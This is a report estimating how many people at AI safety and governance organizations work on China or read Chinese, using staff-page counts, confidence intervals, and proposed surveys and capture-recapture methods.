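- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a ministry think tank, tests AI models for gender bias, violent content and offences against "public order and morality". One of its benchmarks also seems to check whether a model appeals for rights, which might reflect worry about loss of control.
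- Shanghai AI Laboratory aims mainly to support China's AI industry, but it has built a safety benchmark that covers biological, chemical and cyber weapons.
- TC260, a committee of the national standards body, covers many areas of technology. The review advises foreigners to deal with the few individuals who have worked on AI safety standards.
- Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance does policy research, and its leaders have repeatedly expressed concern about extreme risks.
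- The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence develops its own large models. It also hosts an AI safety forum at its yearly conference and helps to run dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists.

The TC260 case shows how quickly a programme can stop qualifying as catastrophic-risk work. An early draft of its technical standard for generative AI mentioned long-term risks, including deception by AI systems and the production of biological weapons. The first draft of the more authoritative national standard, which grew out of the same document, did not mention them. Someone who worked on both drafts would be doing catastrophic-risk work in one year and perhaps not in the next.

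Concordia AI is the clearest example of a catastrophic-risk AI organization in China. In March 2024 it joined the ministry think tank in collecting examples of good practice in managing frontier AI risks. It also explains Chinese AI safety to foreigners in English. Its staff belong in the separate count for mainland China, but a funder who wants to know how much of this work reaches English speakers would need to add them back.

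### Three boundaries

These decisions can be combined to draw three boundaries around the field. The narrow boundary includes independent organizations and university groups that work mainly on AI risk. The middle boundary adds safety teams in companies, government AI institutes, and the relevant programmes of mixed institutes. It matches the definition of a catastrophic-risk AI organization, except that it excludes mainland China. The broad boundary adds the Chinese organizations, the full listed staff of the mixed institutes, and Glass.ai's higher figure for companies.

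| FTEs, based on McAleese's 2025 tables | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent organizations and university groups | 722 | 722 | 722 |
| Company safety and governance teams | 0 | 110 | 378 |
| Government AI bodies outside China | 0 | 136 | 136 |
| Mixed research institutes | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| Bodies in mainland China | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| **Total** | **722** | **988** | **1,361** |
| Non-technical staff within the total | 269 | 394 | 489 |

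The mixed institutes are CSET, the Leverhulme Centre, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The middle column includes a quarter of their staff. The Leverhulme researcher suggested that fraction for his own centre, and it may be wrong for the others. The first row includes about 20 people in the AI teams of charities with wider interests. The company row includes 5 people at Meta, whom Glass.ai didn't look for. The last row of the broad column keeps McAleese's 20 governance staff at companies, because Glass.ai's figure doesn't separate policy staff from engineers.

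The broad total is almost twice the narrow one, but most of the difference comes from technical staff at companies. The non-technical row is the better denominator for the share of people working on China. Even its widest count is about half of the 1,000 people that 80,000 Hours used in 2021 as an upper limit for AI governance.

An estimate that multiplies a surveyed share by a headcount also has to use the same boundary for both. Suppose a survey of independent governance groups finds that 10 percent of staff work on China. Multiplying that share by the 269 non-technical people inside the narrow boundary gives 27 people. Multiplying it by the broad total of 1,361 gives 136, but this assumes that interpretability researchers at Anthropic work on China as often as policy analysts do.

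The middle boundary is the most useful for counting people who work on China, because it includes Carnegie's China specialists but not the rest of its staff. But its total of 988 includes nobody from Carnegie or RAND, since McAleese listed neither. Their China specialists would hardly change that total, but they could substantially change the number of China-focused people, so a staff-page count has to add them by name.

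## The estimate of under 100 people, from a sample of 60

The 80,000 Hours estimate of under 100 people combines two guesses with a tally of 60.

### From 3 in 60 to under 100

80,000 Hours reported in a footnote that three of the 60 people it counted at two organizations in October 2021 were working on China-related topics. The count included affiliates and research fellows as well as staff. The organizations were the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group that left the University of Oxford that year to become an independent non-profit, and the Partnership on AI, which brings companies, academics and charities together to work on responsible AI.

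The argument in the main text has three steps:

1. Fewer than 1,000 people worldwide work full time in AI governance.
2. Fewer than 10 percent of them are actively trying to improve coordination between China and the West.
3. Fewer than 100 people therefore do this work.

Both inputs are upper limits, so the result is an upper limit too. But 80,000 Hours then treats it as the estimate, concluding that "only around 100 people" do this work full time. Even if the field had 1,000 people, the sample's 3 in 60, or 5 percent, would imply only 50, half the quoted figure.

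The footnote supports only the second step. For technical safety, 80,000 Hours estimated a few hundred researchers from the number of employees at organizations it had identified. For governance it gives a "best guess", reasoning only that the pool is probably broader because it includes policy practitioners as well as researchers. In 2022, McAleese counted about 100 non-technical staff, a tenth of that guess. The two figures may not conflict, because McAleese counted people at AI safety organizations, while 80,000 Hours may have meant anyone who works on AI policy, including civil servants.

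### How much 60 people can tell us

Suppose for the moment that 80,000 Hours had drawn its 60 people at random from the whole field. A sample with three China people in it could easily come from a field where the true share is 3 percent, or 10 percent. A confidence interval gives the range of true shares that would fit the sample reasonably well. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, recommends the Wilson interval:

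$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the sample share (0.05), $n$ is the sample size (60), and $z$ sets the confidence level (1.96 for 95 percent). The numerator is 0.0820 ± 0.0638 and the denominator is 1.064, so the limits are 1.7 percent and 13.7 percent.

The more familiar formula, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, would put the lower limit at −0.5 percent, which is impossible. NIST gives this problem as a reason to prefer Wilson's method. NIST also describes an exact method for small samples and rare outcomes. That method gives 1.0 to 13.9 percent here, so using it instead of Wilson's would hardly change the interval.

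The table applies these shares to three possible sizes of the field.

| Size of the governance field | At 5 percent, as in the sample | 95 percent Wilson interval | At 10 percent, the 80,000 Hours limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (McAleese, 2022) | 5 | 2 to 14 | 10 |
| 500 (McAleese, 2025) | 25 | 9 to 69 | 50 |
| 1,000 (80,000 Hours, 2021) | 50 | 17 to 137 | 100 |

The 10 percent limit falls inside the interval, so the sample doesn't establish it. If exactly 10 percent of the field had worked on China, a random sample of 60 would still have contained three or fewer such people about 14 percent of the time.

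The result also depends heavily on how 80,000 Hours classified individuals. In a field of 1,000, each person in the sample represents nearly 17 people. If 80,000 Hours had classified one of the three as working on something else, the estimate would have dropped from 50 to 33. Classifying one more person as working on China would have raised it to 67.

### Two organizations, chosen by hand

80,000 Hours counted everyone at two organizations it considered prominent, so the sample was not random. The count has no sampling error for those two organizations, but the Wilson interval is too narrow for the rest of the field. This is because a group with one China specialist is more likely than average to have a second, and many groups have none.

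Survey statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of people counted per organization and $\rho$ measures how alike colleagues are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers) to 1 (all the same). If each organization had 30 people and $\rho$ were 0.1, the 60 people would give as much information as 15 people picked independently. The interval would then run from 0.7 to 27 percent, or from 7 to about 270 people in a field of 1,000. The 0.1 is only an illustration, and two organizations are too few to estimate the real value.

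The choice of organizations could have biased the share in either direction. GovAI was probably more interested in China than most governance groups. Its work in 2020 included a syllabus on AI and China, and its researchers included Jeffrey Ding, who writes the ChinAI newsletter. GovAI's 2021 annual report lists four publications and talks with "China" or "Chinese" in the title. Ding wrote or spoke in three of them. CSET published the fourth, by GovAI affiliate Remco Zwetsloot and two co-authors, on American visa restrictions for Chinese students. So GovAI's visible work on China depended on very few people, and it could have looked quite different in a year without Ding.

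On the other hand, the sample leaves out most of the places one would look for China specialists. 80,000 Hours' original review named four think tanks for people who want to analyse Chinese AI from the United States or Britain: CSET, the Center for a New American Security, the Brookings Institution and GovAI. Only GovAI was in the sample. The review also praised the translation work of CSET and Stanford's DigiChina project, but their staff could have been counted only if they were also GovAI affiliates.

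The Partnership on AI has a broad remit. In 2021 it published white papers on fairer algorithmic decisions, responsible sourcing of data enrichment services (the labelling and cleaning of training data), and managing the risks of AI research. Only the last is close to catastrophic risk. If all three people who read Chinese or worked on China were at GovAI, and the two organizations were about the same size, the share was 10 percent at GovAI and 5 percent across both. The Partnership's staff belong in a sample of AI governance in the wide sense, but most of them don't belong in a sample of catastrophic-risk AI organizations.

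The sample also counts affiliates as staff. At the end of 2020, GovAI had a core team of 9 researchers and a network of 21 affiliates and collaborators. Many of the affiliates had their main jobs elsewhere, including Cullen O'Keefe at OpenAI, Andrew Trask at DeepMind, Peter Cihon at GitHub, and Zwetsloot and Helen Toner at CSET. If those numbers were similar in October 2021, GovAI supplied about half of the sample, and people outside its core team made up about a third. A CSET researcher with a GovAI affiliation would be counted here and again in any count of CSET staff.

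Without those 21 people, the sample shrinks to 39. 80,000 Hours doesn't name the three who worked on China, so any number of them could be among the 39, and the share could be anywhere from 0 to 7.7 percent. GovAI's team page in 2026 still lists affiliates and adjunct fellows who have jobs elsewhere, so anyone who repeats the count has to decide whether to include them.

### Chinese topics, coordination and the Chinese language

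In the first sentence of the footnote, 80,000 Hours refers to people working on coordination between China and the West, but in the second, which contains the numbers, it refers to people working on "China-related topics", a wider category. For example, Ding's 2021 essay on China's role in bodies that set international technical standards also identifies areas where the United States can preserve its interests in cyberspace, according to GovAI's summary. That reads more like advice on competing with China than on coordinating with it. If even one of the three people was doing that kind of work, at most 3.3 percent of the sample was working on coordination.

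Some work on coordination is not specifically about China. In 2021 Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, GovAI's founder, published a history of the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 to put nuclear technology under international control, to draw lessons for governing powerful technologies today. 80,000 Hours recommends research on cooperative AI, which studies how machines and people can solve problems of cooperation, as one of its China-related career paths. A tally of China-related topics would probably miss both. These omissions might offset the competition-minded work that the tally includes, but nobody has checked.

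The claim is also about people working "on a full-time basis", but the footnote doesn't mention hours. A GovAI fellow who wrote one paper on China and three on other topics would not be China-focused. If 80,000 Hours counted such a fellow as working on China-related topics, fewer than three people were China-focused.

The estimate also doesn't account for language ability. 80,000 Hours says that Mandarin would help a think-tank analyst, but it did not record who among the 60 could read Chinese. The three people who worked on China may all have been able to. Some of the other 57 very likely could, since both organizations recruit internationally.

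### An old figure on a revised page

In the current version of the review, 80,000 Hours cites a Chinese governance framework and a Shanghai dialogue on AI safety from 2025, describes a visa programme that China launched in October 2025, and lists Chinese think tanks "as of 2026" instead of the original "as of 2021". It did not change the estimate or the wording of its footnote.

Only the conclusion is dated 2021. The steps leading up to it are in the present tense, so a reader in 2026 could take them as current. One step is that there are only a few hundred full-time technical safety researchers, which no longer fits McAleese's 2025 count of about 600. The ceiling of 1,000 for governance still fits his count of 500 non-technical staff.

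The share is probably the most outdated part of the estimate. GovAI raised $3.8 million in 2021 and made growing its team the main priority for the following year, so it soon differed from the organization that 80,000 Hours had counted. Ding is now a professor at George Washington University and sits on GovAI's board. Many of the newer jobs in McAleese's count are at the European AI Office and at campaign groups, where few people are likely to work on China, and this would have lowered the share. American concern about Chinese AI has grown since 2021, which may have raised it. Multiplying 5 percent by 500 gives 25 people for 2025, but this assumes that these changes cancelled out.

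### What the estimate can support

80,000 Hours calls its numbers rough and the review a "shallow investigation". It wanted the estimate for career advice, and the estimate works well enough for that. On 80,000 Hours' neglectedness scale, 17 people would score about 9.5 and 137 people about 7.7, and a careers adviser would call the work neglected at either score.

The tally is also good evidence against very large numbers. If 400 people in a field of 1,000 had been working on China in 2021, a sample of 60 would have included about 24 of them on average. The sample had only three, which would be unlikely even if the two organizations were badly chosen. The number was most likely in the tens, and possibly somewhat over 100 if the field was as large as 80,000 Hours allowed.

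A funder needs a more precise estimate, because ten newly trained analysts would increase a group of 20 by half but a group of 90 by only a ninth. A larger sample would narrow the range only if somebody also established how many people work in AI governance, the less certain of the two inputs. Listing the China specialists at each organization by name would avoid the need for that total.

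## Counting staff organization by organization

Counting by name finds only people whose work their organizations describe publicly, so the total is a minimum. At the organizations below, 11 to 24 people outside mainland China work mainly on China, or 8 to 18 full-time equivalents (FTEs). Public evidence of an ability to read Chinese exists for only three of these people.

### Rules for coding people

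The list starts with GovAI, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the Safe AI Forum (SAIF), the Oxford China Policy Lab, the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance and Concordia AI. It also includes the staff who work on AI and China at Carnegie, CSET and RAND, and two newer groups, the China sub-group of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the Future of Life Institute's doctoral fellowship on US-China AI governance.

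The rules are:

1. Researchers are people with research titles. Leave out staff who work on operations, hiring, communications or events. Leave out affiliates too, unless a group consists mostly of affiliates.
2. Under the strict rule, a person is China-focused if their own title, biography or latest paper is mainly about China or relations with China. Under the loose rule, anyone in a programme devoted to China also qualifies, and so does anyone who names China as one of several subjects.
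3. A person is a Chinese reader only if a biography, a degree in Chinese, a published translation or a citation of Chinese-language sources shows it. A name, birthplace or job in Beijing is never evidence.
4. Each person counts once, at their main job.
5. A full-time post is 1 FTE, a student's part in the work is 0.5, and a nonresident scholar, outside affiliate or newsletter writer is 0.2.

The count uses two China rules because nobody outside an organization can check whether someone spends more than half the week on China. The FTE weights are guesses. If the doctoral students worked full time on their subject, the strict total would rise by 1.5.

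The language rule leaves out people who very probably read Chinese. According to a biography published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, one SAIF researcher previously worked on Chinese technology policy at Sinolytics, Trivium China and the Mercator Institute for China Studies, all of which specialize in China. It would be odd to hold all those jobs without reading Chinese, but the biography doesn't mention languages. Another SAIF researcher has a master's degree in global affairs from Tsinghua University, which isn't enough either because Tsinghua teaches its best-known global affairs degree, the Schwarzman Scholars programme, in English.

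The Carnegie Endowment's *China AI Initiative* draws on Chinese-language sources but doesn't identify which of its members read them. Because one reader would be enough, the table lists one Chinese reader for Carnegie.

### The count

| Organization | Researchers | China-focused, strict to loose | FTEs on China | Shown to read Chinese | Date of page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | 27 | 1 | 1 | | 19 November 2026 |
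| IAPS | | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 | 0 | Undated profiles |
| Safe AI Forum | 5 | 2 to 5 | 1.2 to 4.2 | 1 | 22 November 2026 |
| Oxford China Policy Lab | | 1 to 3 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 1 | Undated profiles |
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | 61 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 1.2 | | 15 April 2026 |
| Carnegie, China AI Initiative | 8 | 4 to 7 | 3.2 to 6.2 | 1 | 1 December 2026 |
| Future of Life Institute fellowship | 3 | 2 | 1 | | 19 January 2026 |
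| Simon Institute | | | | | |
| CSET | | | | | |
| RAND | | | | | |
| **Total outside mainland China** | | **11 to 24** | **7.9 to 18.1** | **3** | |
| Concordia AI, Beijing | | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | | Undated profiles |

A blank means there was nothing to code, while a zero means there were biographies but none showed the trait being counted. No staff page turned up for CSET, RAND, the Simon Institute or Concordia AI. The Oxford China Policy Lab's site would not open, so its row relies on biographies its members have published elsewhere. IAPS introduces only three people on its careers page, under the heading "Some of Our Team". The 61 people counted for the Oxford Martin initiative include advisers, visiting fellows and many affiliates with jobs elsewhere.

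### Who is in each row

The Carnegie Endowment has the largest group. Its China team has ten people, including two managers from other parts of Carnegie, one of whom directs its Europe programme. Four of the other eight meet the strict rule: co-directors Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer, a nonresident scholar who studies Chinese industrial policy, and an analyst who co-wrote a paper on China's investment in robots. The loose rule adds a research assistant and two visiting researchers, who combine work on China with work on biosecurity or international governance. The eighth person works mainly at GovAI.

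The Carnegie team writes about China's AI industry, regulation and competition with the United States, and holds discussions between American and Chinese experts. Not all of this work is about catastrophic risk. Singer works on AI safety and runs unofficial dialogues between the two countries, and Sheehan has traced how face-swapping apps and investigative journalists influenced Chinese regulation. The industrial-policy scholar and the robotics analyst work on China, but they are harder to count as catastrophic-risk staff. Without them, the strict total would fall from 11 to 9.

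SAIF is smaller but much closer to the subject. It runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where scientists from different countries discuss extreme risks. According to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025), it began as a project inside FAR.AI in 2023 and is now an independent non-profit. SAIF also leads a research group in MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors. It says the group works on international coordination "with a focus on China and the West". MATS's *Safe AI Forum* page lists three SAIF researchers as mentors. One works on coordination between the United States and China, which meets the strict rule. Another studies possible agreements between the leading AI powers. The third is SAIF's director, Fynn Heide, who studied Chinese AI policy at GovAI before joining.

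A fourth researcher joined SAIF from Concordia AI. One MATS profile still listed Concordia as his organization at the top, though the biography below it listed SAIF. Relying on the label would have placed him in Beijing. He works on risk thresholds for AI agents and on monitoring agents after release, so he qualifies only under the loose rule. SAIF's managing director and head of events don't count because neither does research.

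The fifth person in SAIF's row writes its newsletter. The Safe AI Forum's *Welcome to the China AI Bulletin* lists the newsletter's topics as Chinese safety papers, new regulations and standards, diplomacy, and export controls. The writer's biography on ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, also lists her as a Concordia affiliate and a policy fellow at Yale, with a degree in computer science and Chinese. She meets the strict rule through the newsletter and the language rule through her degree. A fortnightly newsletter isn't a full-time job, so she adds one person but only 0.2 FTEs.

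IAPS has had a team for international governance and China since its launch, according to *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*. It now calls this work "international strategy and China", one of its three areas alongside frontier security and compute governance, which is policy on the chips and data centres used for AI. Only Karson Elmgren meets the strict rule. He is a senior researcher who focuses on China, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's profile of him. A second researcher divides her work between international AI governance and AI in China. A third, Oliver Guest, co-wrote the paper on China's AI safety association with Singer and Elmgren. He also co-wrote a paper on the future of the international AI summits, which IAPS tags as being about China. That looks more like international governance than China work, so he qualifies only under the loose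 rule.

The two Oxford groups are harder to separate. The Oxford China Policy Lab calls itself a hub of China-focused research that aims to reduce global risks from US-China competition. In the lab's newsletter, *How the UK can compete in AI, changing seasons & more*, Sam Hogg reports that colleagues briefed dozens of diplomats, officials and leaders over a year. The lab's director, Kayla Blomquist, is a doctoral student and former American diplomat who studies what drives US-China competition in AI. One research fellow is taking an MBA and works on international AI governance. Another is taking a master's degree, holds research posts in two groups, and has a project with the OECD. The lab therefore has several members but may do less work than two full-time employees would.

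The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says in *China AI Governance* that its sub-group aims to explain China's AI industry and approach to governance, and to look for areas where governments could agree. It thinks such research remains scarce. The initiative doesn't say who belongs to the sub-group, but the last seven people on its staff list are probably the members, because four of them are already counted at Carnegie, SAIF, the Policy Lab or Concordia. 80,000 Hours has also interviewed a fifth about the risk that competition over AI leads to war. The three not already counted add to the total only under the loose rule.

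GovAI, one of the two organizations in the 2021 sample, publishes only the names and titles of its staff. Its *Team* page shows that 27 of its 60 staff have research titles, but not what they work on. The count includes one GovAI research scholar who studies AI regulation in China, but only because Carnegie, where she is a nonresident scholar, describes her work and mentions her GovAI post. Other GovAI researchers may also work on China but have no biography elsewhere that shows it.

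Repeating the 80,000 Hours method at GovAI today would mean also counting its 26 affiliates and adjunct fellows, for a total of 86 people. Two of the 86 have visible work on China: the research scholar and Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI. That is 2.3 percent, less than half the 5 percent in the 2021 sample. 80,000 Hours probably knew more about the people it counted than their titles, so the comparison is unfair to GovAI.

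The Future of Life Institute's *US-China AI Governance Fellows* page lists three people, without biographies. One is Blomquist, who is counted at the Policy Lab. The other two qualify under the strict rule solely because the fellowship's title indicates that its subject includes China.

The Simon Institute is a think tank in Geneva that studies international AI governance and trains diplomats, according to Digital Watch's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*. Its row in the table is blank, but Julia Chen, an independent researcher who specialises in Chinese AI safety and regulation, lists it among her current or former clients. She worked in Beijing for six years and describes her Mandarin as advanced. She isn't in the table because she isn't on anyone's staff. Including her would add one to both the strict total and the number shown to read Chinese.

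Only two of Concordia AI's staff appear in English-language profiles, because of their affiliations with GovAI and Oxford. One is a senior programme manager whose work, according to her Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative profile, includes dealing with the United Nations and the AI summits, unofficial dialogues, and publishing research on AI safety in China. McAleese put Concordia at 8 FTEs in 2025, so the profiles cover only part of its staff.

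### One person on several lists

Under the loose rule, the eight groups with entries in the table have 36 listings, which cover 26 different people. Scott Singer is on three of the lists because he is a fellow at Carnegie, co-founded and directs the Oxford China Policy Lab, and is an affiliate of the Oxford Martin initiative, according to his Just Security profile. Blomquist is also on three, and six others are on two each. Adding up the team pages would have overstated the number of people by almost two fifths.

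Shared affiliations also make the field look better covered than it is. A funder who saw China programmes at Carnegie, the Policy Lab and Oxford Martin might think that each could take on a new project, but requests to all three could end up with the same person. Shared affiliations do let a small group check translations with colleagues elsewhere, and they can help a paper draw on two think tanks, as Singer's work with Elmgren and Guest did.

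### The three boundaries

The narrow boundary excludes Carnegie, a mixed institute, and only the broad one includes mainland China. The Oxford China Policy Lab could fall within the narrow boundary or only the middle one, because its stated purpose is to reduce risks from great-power competition, not from AI. It is in the narrow one here because the members with public biographies mostly study AI.

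| | China-focused, strict | China-focused, loose | FTEs, strict | FTEs, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 7 | 17 | 4.7 | 11.9 |
| Middle | 11 | 24 | 7.9 | 18.1 |
| Broad | 11 | 26 | 7.9 | 20.1 |

Everyone added between the narrow and middle rows works at Carnegie, because the count includes nobody from a company safety team or a government AI institute. Some staff at those teams and institutes very likely work on China. CSET and RAND staff would also be added in the middle row, so that row is probably the largest undercount.

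The broad row is barely larger because it includes only the two people at Concordia whose work is public. McAleese's figure for mainland China was 45 FTEs. Adding all of them to the middle row would give 63 FTEs, more than two thirds of them in China. Many of the people in China do technical research rather than work on China, so the broad total depends almost entirely on how one classifies a few Chinese laboratories.

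Three specialist groups, Carnegie, SAIF and the Oxford China Policy Lab, account for 7 of the 11 people under the strict rule and 15 of the 24 under the loose one. The other 4 (strict) or 9 (loose) are spread over GovAI, IAPS, the Oxford Martin initiative and the Future of Life Institute's fellowship. General AI governance organizations therefore usually have one China specialist or a few on one team. If Carnegie closed its initiative, the strict total would fall by more than a third.

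The result is surprisingly close to the old 5 percent share. The count amounts to 2.0 to 4.6 percent of the 394 non-technical FTEs inside the middle boundary in 2025. Inside the narrow boundary, which had 269, the range is 1.7 to 4.4 percent. These percentages are rough because McAleese's totals leave out IAPS and Carnegie, whose staff are in the count, so the true denominators are somewhat larger. But the count also includes no one from CSET or RAND. There is no sign in these numbers that the share working on China has grown much since 2021, although the number of people very likely has.

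### Posts and money since 2021

GovAI had a core team of 9 researchers at the end of 2020 and now has 27 people with research titles, but its visible work on China has not grown in proportion. Most of the growth in China work has come from new organizations and programmes. SAIF dates from 2023, IAPS also opened after the 2021 tally, and the Future of Life Institute announced its doctoral fellowships in September 2024. These three account for 5 of the 11 people who meet the strict rule, so nearly half of them hold posts that didn't exist when 80,000 Hours made its estimate.

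Some of the people in the new posts had already worked in the field. Of the four researchers at SAIF, three had been at GovAI, one as an intern, one as a winter fellow and Heide as a research scholar, and the fourth came from Concordia. Elmgren worked at RAND, CSET and OpenAI before IAPS. According to Just Security's profile, Blomquist was also recently a fellow at GovAI. Counting each new post as a new specialist would therefore overestimate the field's growth, since some people moved from one small group to another. GovAI has only one China researcher, but it has also trained people who now do this work elsewhere.

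In 2024 Concordia advertised on the jobs site HiredChina for a *Research Manager/Researcher, International AI Governance* in Singapore, to write about AI safety in China, international frameworks and the views of Singapore and Southeast Asia. That post falls inside the middle boundary because Singapore is outside mainland China, even though Concordia is in Beijing. In 2025 Concordia advertised a part-time post in Beijing, *Researcher, AI x Biosecurity*, to work on policy and threat models involving AI and the life sciences. The advertisements are evidence that Concordia wanted to expand, but not that it filled either post.

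Fellowships have a low share of people working on China. IAPS named 27 people as its *2025 AI Policy Fellows*. Two, about 7 percent, specialise in US-China relations or competition. Another fellow had done an independent study of Chinese computing power, and one more wrote a master's thesis on China's semiconductor policy. None of the 27 biographies includes evidence of reading Chinese, although one fellow had spent a year at Tsinghua. The table excludes these fellows because a fellowship lasts only a few months.

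SAIF's requirements for its MATS fellows are a better guide to what organizations want. SAIF looked for a good understanding of Chinese AI governance (including the main institutions and trends), knowledge of international AI policy and of biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, and some understanding of US-China relations. It did not ask for Chinese language skills. An applicant could meet every requirement by reading translations and newsletters, including SAIF's own. This may be sensible for a short fellowship, since much of the relevant debate is in English, but it means that organizations can add posts on China without adding people who read Chinese.

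Some people work on China without holding a specialist post. In spring 2026 Elmgren travelled to China with Steven Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology and Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network to discuss the risk of losing control of AI with Chinese experts. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) stress that they went as researchers and policy practitioners, not as government representatives. Of the three, only Elmgren has a post that meets the strict rule. Kelly and Beall each spent some days working on China without becoming China-focused.

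Growth in funding is much harder to trace than growth in posts. The Future of Life Institute's fellowship is the only grant programme among these groups dedicated to US-China AI governance, and it had three named fellows by January 2026, sixteen months after it was announced. They are doctoral students, so some may not look for full-time work until later in the decade. No budget for China work turned up for any other group. IAPS had no vacancies of any kind on 21 November 2026, which could mean that it lacked money for new posts or had just filled them, or may not be significant.

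## Estimating the people whom staff pages miss

The count of 11 to 24 people misses anyone who regularly reads Chinese for an AI safety organization but isn't on its team page. Translators are a likely example. 80,000 Hours suggests contract work for people who want to translate AI safety material. It also suggests that native Mandarin speakers advise publishers on Chinese editions of books, as advisers did for *Life 3.0* and *Human Compatible*, and that researchers who can't get a full-time job at a group like GovAI volunteer there or take contracts on China projects. Independent writers such as Julia Chen work for several organizations without belonging to any of them. A master's student writing a thesis on Chinese AI regulation may appear only on a university page.

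Staff pages also miss people at AI companies whose job titles don't mention their work on China. 80,000 Hours thinks the leading American and British AI companies rarely advertise policy jobs that focus on China, and suggests that people with a China background create the work from inside, for example by starting research collaborations with Chinese laboratories or advising colleagues on how people in China will react to an announcement. Someone doing this might have the title "policy manager", and the company might not want to publicize the work, since some Western companies worry about how the press and politicians will react to contact with China.

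Some people also have reason to leave China out of their biographies. 80,000 Hours has heard that a background in China, possibly even a visit, can exclude people from some Western government jobs. It also cites the law firm Nixon Peabody, which noticed a sharp increase in early 2025 in investigations of researchers with ties to China. I found no measurement of how many people hide the skill, but the incentive depends on the job. A China analyst at a think tank benefits from listing Mandarin, while an interpretability researcher gains nothing by listing it and may fear that it would hurt them. Staff pages therefore probably miss people who read Chinese on technical teams much more often than they miss China specialists.

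### Asking people directly

A survey could reach all these people if it asked the right question. "Do you speak Chinese?" doesn't measure reading, and "Are you fluent?" means different things to different people. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* faced a similar problem when it asked people how engaged they were in effective altruism. It described each of five levels with examples, such as subscribing to a podcast or organizing a local group. A question about Chinese could use the same approach:

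- I can't read Chinese.
- I can get the gist of a news article.
- I can read a regulation or technical paper in my own field, and would notice if a machine translation got a clause wrong.
- I can also tell what a Party document implies beyond its literal wording.

Anyone who chose either of the last two answers would count as able to read Chinese. A separate question should cover the share of working time each person spent on China in the past month. The survey doesn't need questions about nationality or birthplace, which might lead people who worry about scrutiny to stop answering.

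Anonymity is hard to guarantee in such a small field, because "reads Chinese, works at a think tank in Geneva" may describe only one person. Rethink Priorities knew of senior figures in effective altruism who feared that their survey answers would identify them, and advised them to skip questions such as city and employer. A survey of people who read Chinese could ask for the type of organization instead of the employer's name, which is enough to apply the narrow, middle and broad boundaries.

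Estimating a population from survey responses requires knowing the response rate. Rethink Priorities estimated its own rate by comparing answers with outside figures. For example, 613 respondents said they were members of the Effective Altruism Forum, which had about 1,522 active accounts, and 907 said they belonged to local groups, whose organizers reported 2,124 regular attendees. Both comparisons suggest a response rate of about 40 percent. At that rate, the 926 highly engaged respondents came from a population of about 2,315. Rethink Priorities had no such check for moderately engaged people. The whole community had 4,758 members if 30 percent of that group responded, or 9,645 if 10 percent did.

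A survey will misstate the share of Chinese readers if they answer at a different rate from everyone else. In a hypothetical field of 1,000 people, 100 read Chinese. If 20 percent of the Chinese readers and 40 percent of the others answer, the survey gets 20 Chinese readers among 380 responses, or about 5 percent instead of 10. The error could go the other way if the invitation advertises a survey of China expertise. If 60 percent of the Chinese readers and 30 percent of the others answered, Chinese readers would make up about 18 percent of responses.

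Surveying organizations would take fewer responses than surveying individuals, but each refusal would matter more. In 2024, Rethink Priorities, the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours surveyed a number of effective altruism organizations about talent and got seven responses. A director also may not know which engineers read Chinese.

I found no AI safety survey that asked whether people read Chinese or work on China. *Your specific attitudes towards AI safety* was designed to compare people by occupation, age and country, with about 100 responses expected. Country is a poor substitute for language, since the interpretability researcher from Chengdu would probably answer "United Kingdom". *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* covers earlier surveys that asked what would help people and why they did not work on AI safety. The Jamestown Foundation's *How Do Elite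 Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI* reports students' opinions, not who works in the field. Adding a language question to a survey that already reaches these people would be cheaper than starting a new one.

### Searching publications

A search of publications can find people who wouldn't answer questions. A researcher could collect the English-language AI safety papers and reports of the past three years and search their references for Chinese characters, titles in pinyin (Chinese written in the Latin alphabet) and links to Chinese government sites. The researcher would then remove references to English translations, such as CSET's, and check the remaining authors by hand.

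This method finds Chinese readers, whatever they work on, and misses China-focused staff who rely on published translations. It also identifies Chinese-language documents more reliably than the people who read them. The 80,000 Hours review cites a Mandarin article on whether people who have studied abroad can still join the Chinese civil service, but the citation doesn't show who read it. The Carnegie paper on China's AI safety association has three authors and hundreds of Chinese-language sources, so counting all three as readers might be too many and counting only one too few.

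Citing a Chinese source is now weaker evidence that an author reads Chinese, because machine translation lets people cite a Chinese regulation after reading it only in English. The search also misses company staff whose work stays internal and most technical researchers who read Chinese, since those researchers can cite Chinese laboratories' English papers.

### Comparing two lists

A staff-page list and a publication list would both be incomplete, but the overlap between them can give a rough estimate of how many people both missed. Biologists developed this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and count how many of the next catch are marked.

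Dulce Rubio, Kennedy and Jewell (2026), in *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates*, derive the basic formula. Let $N$ be the unknown number of people, and let each person have a chance $p_1$ of being on one list and $p_2$ of being on the other. If being on one list doesn't affect the chance of being on the other, the expected number on both is $N p_1 p_2$. The lists contain $n_1$ and $n_2$ people, so $n_1/N$ estimates $p_1$ and $n_2/N$ estimates $p_2$. If $m$ people are on both lists, then:

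$$m = N \times \frac{n_1}{N} \times \frac{n_2}{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{N}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

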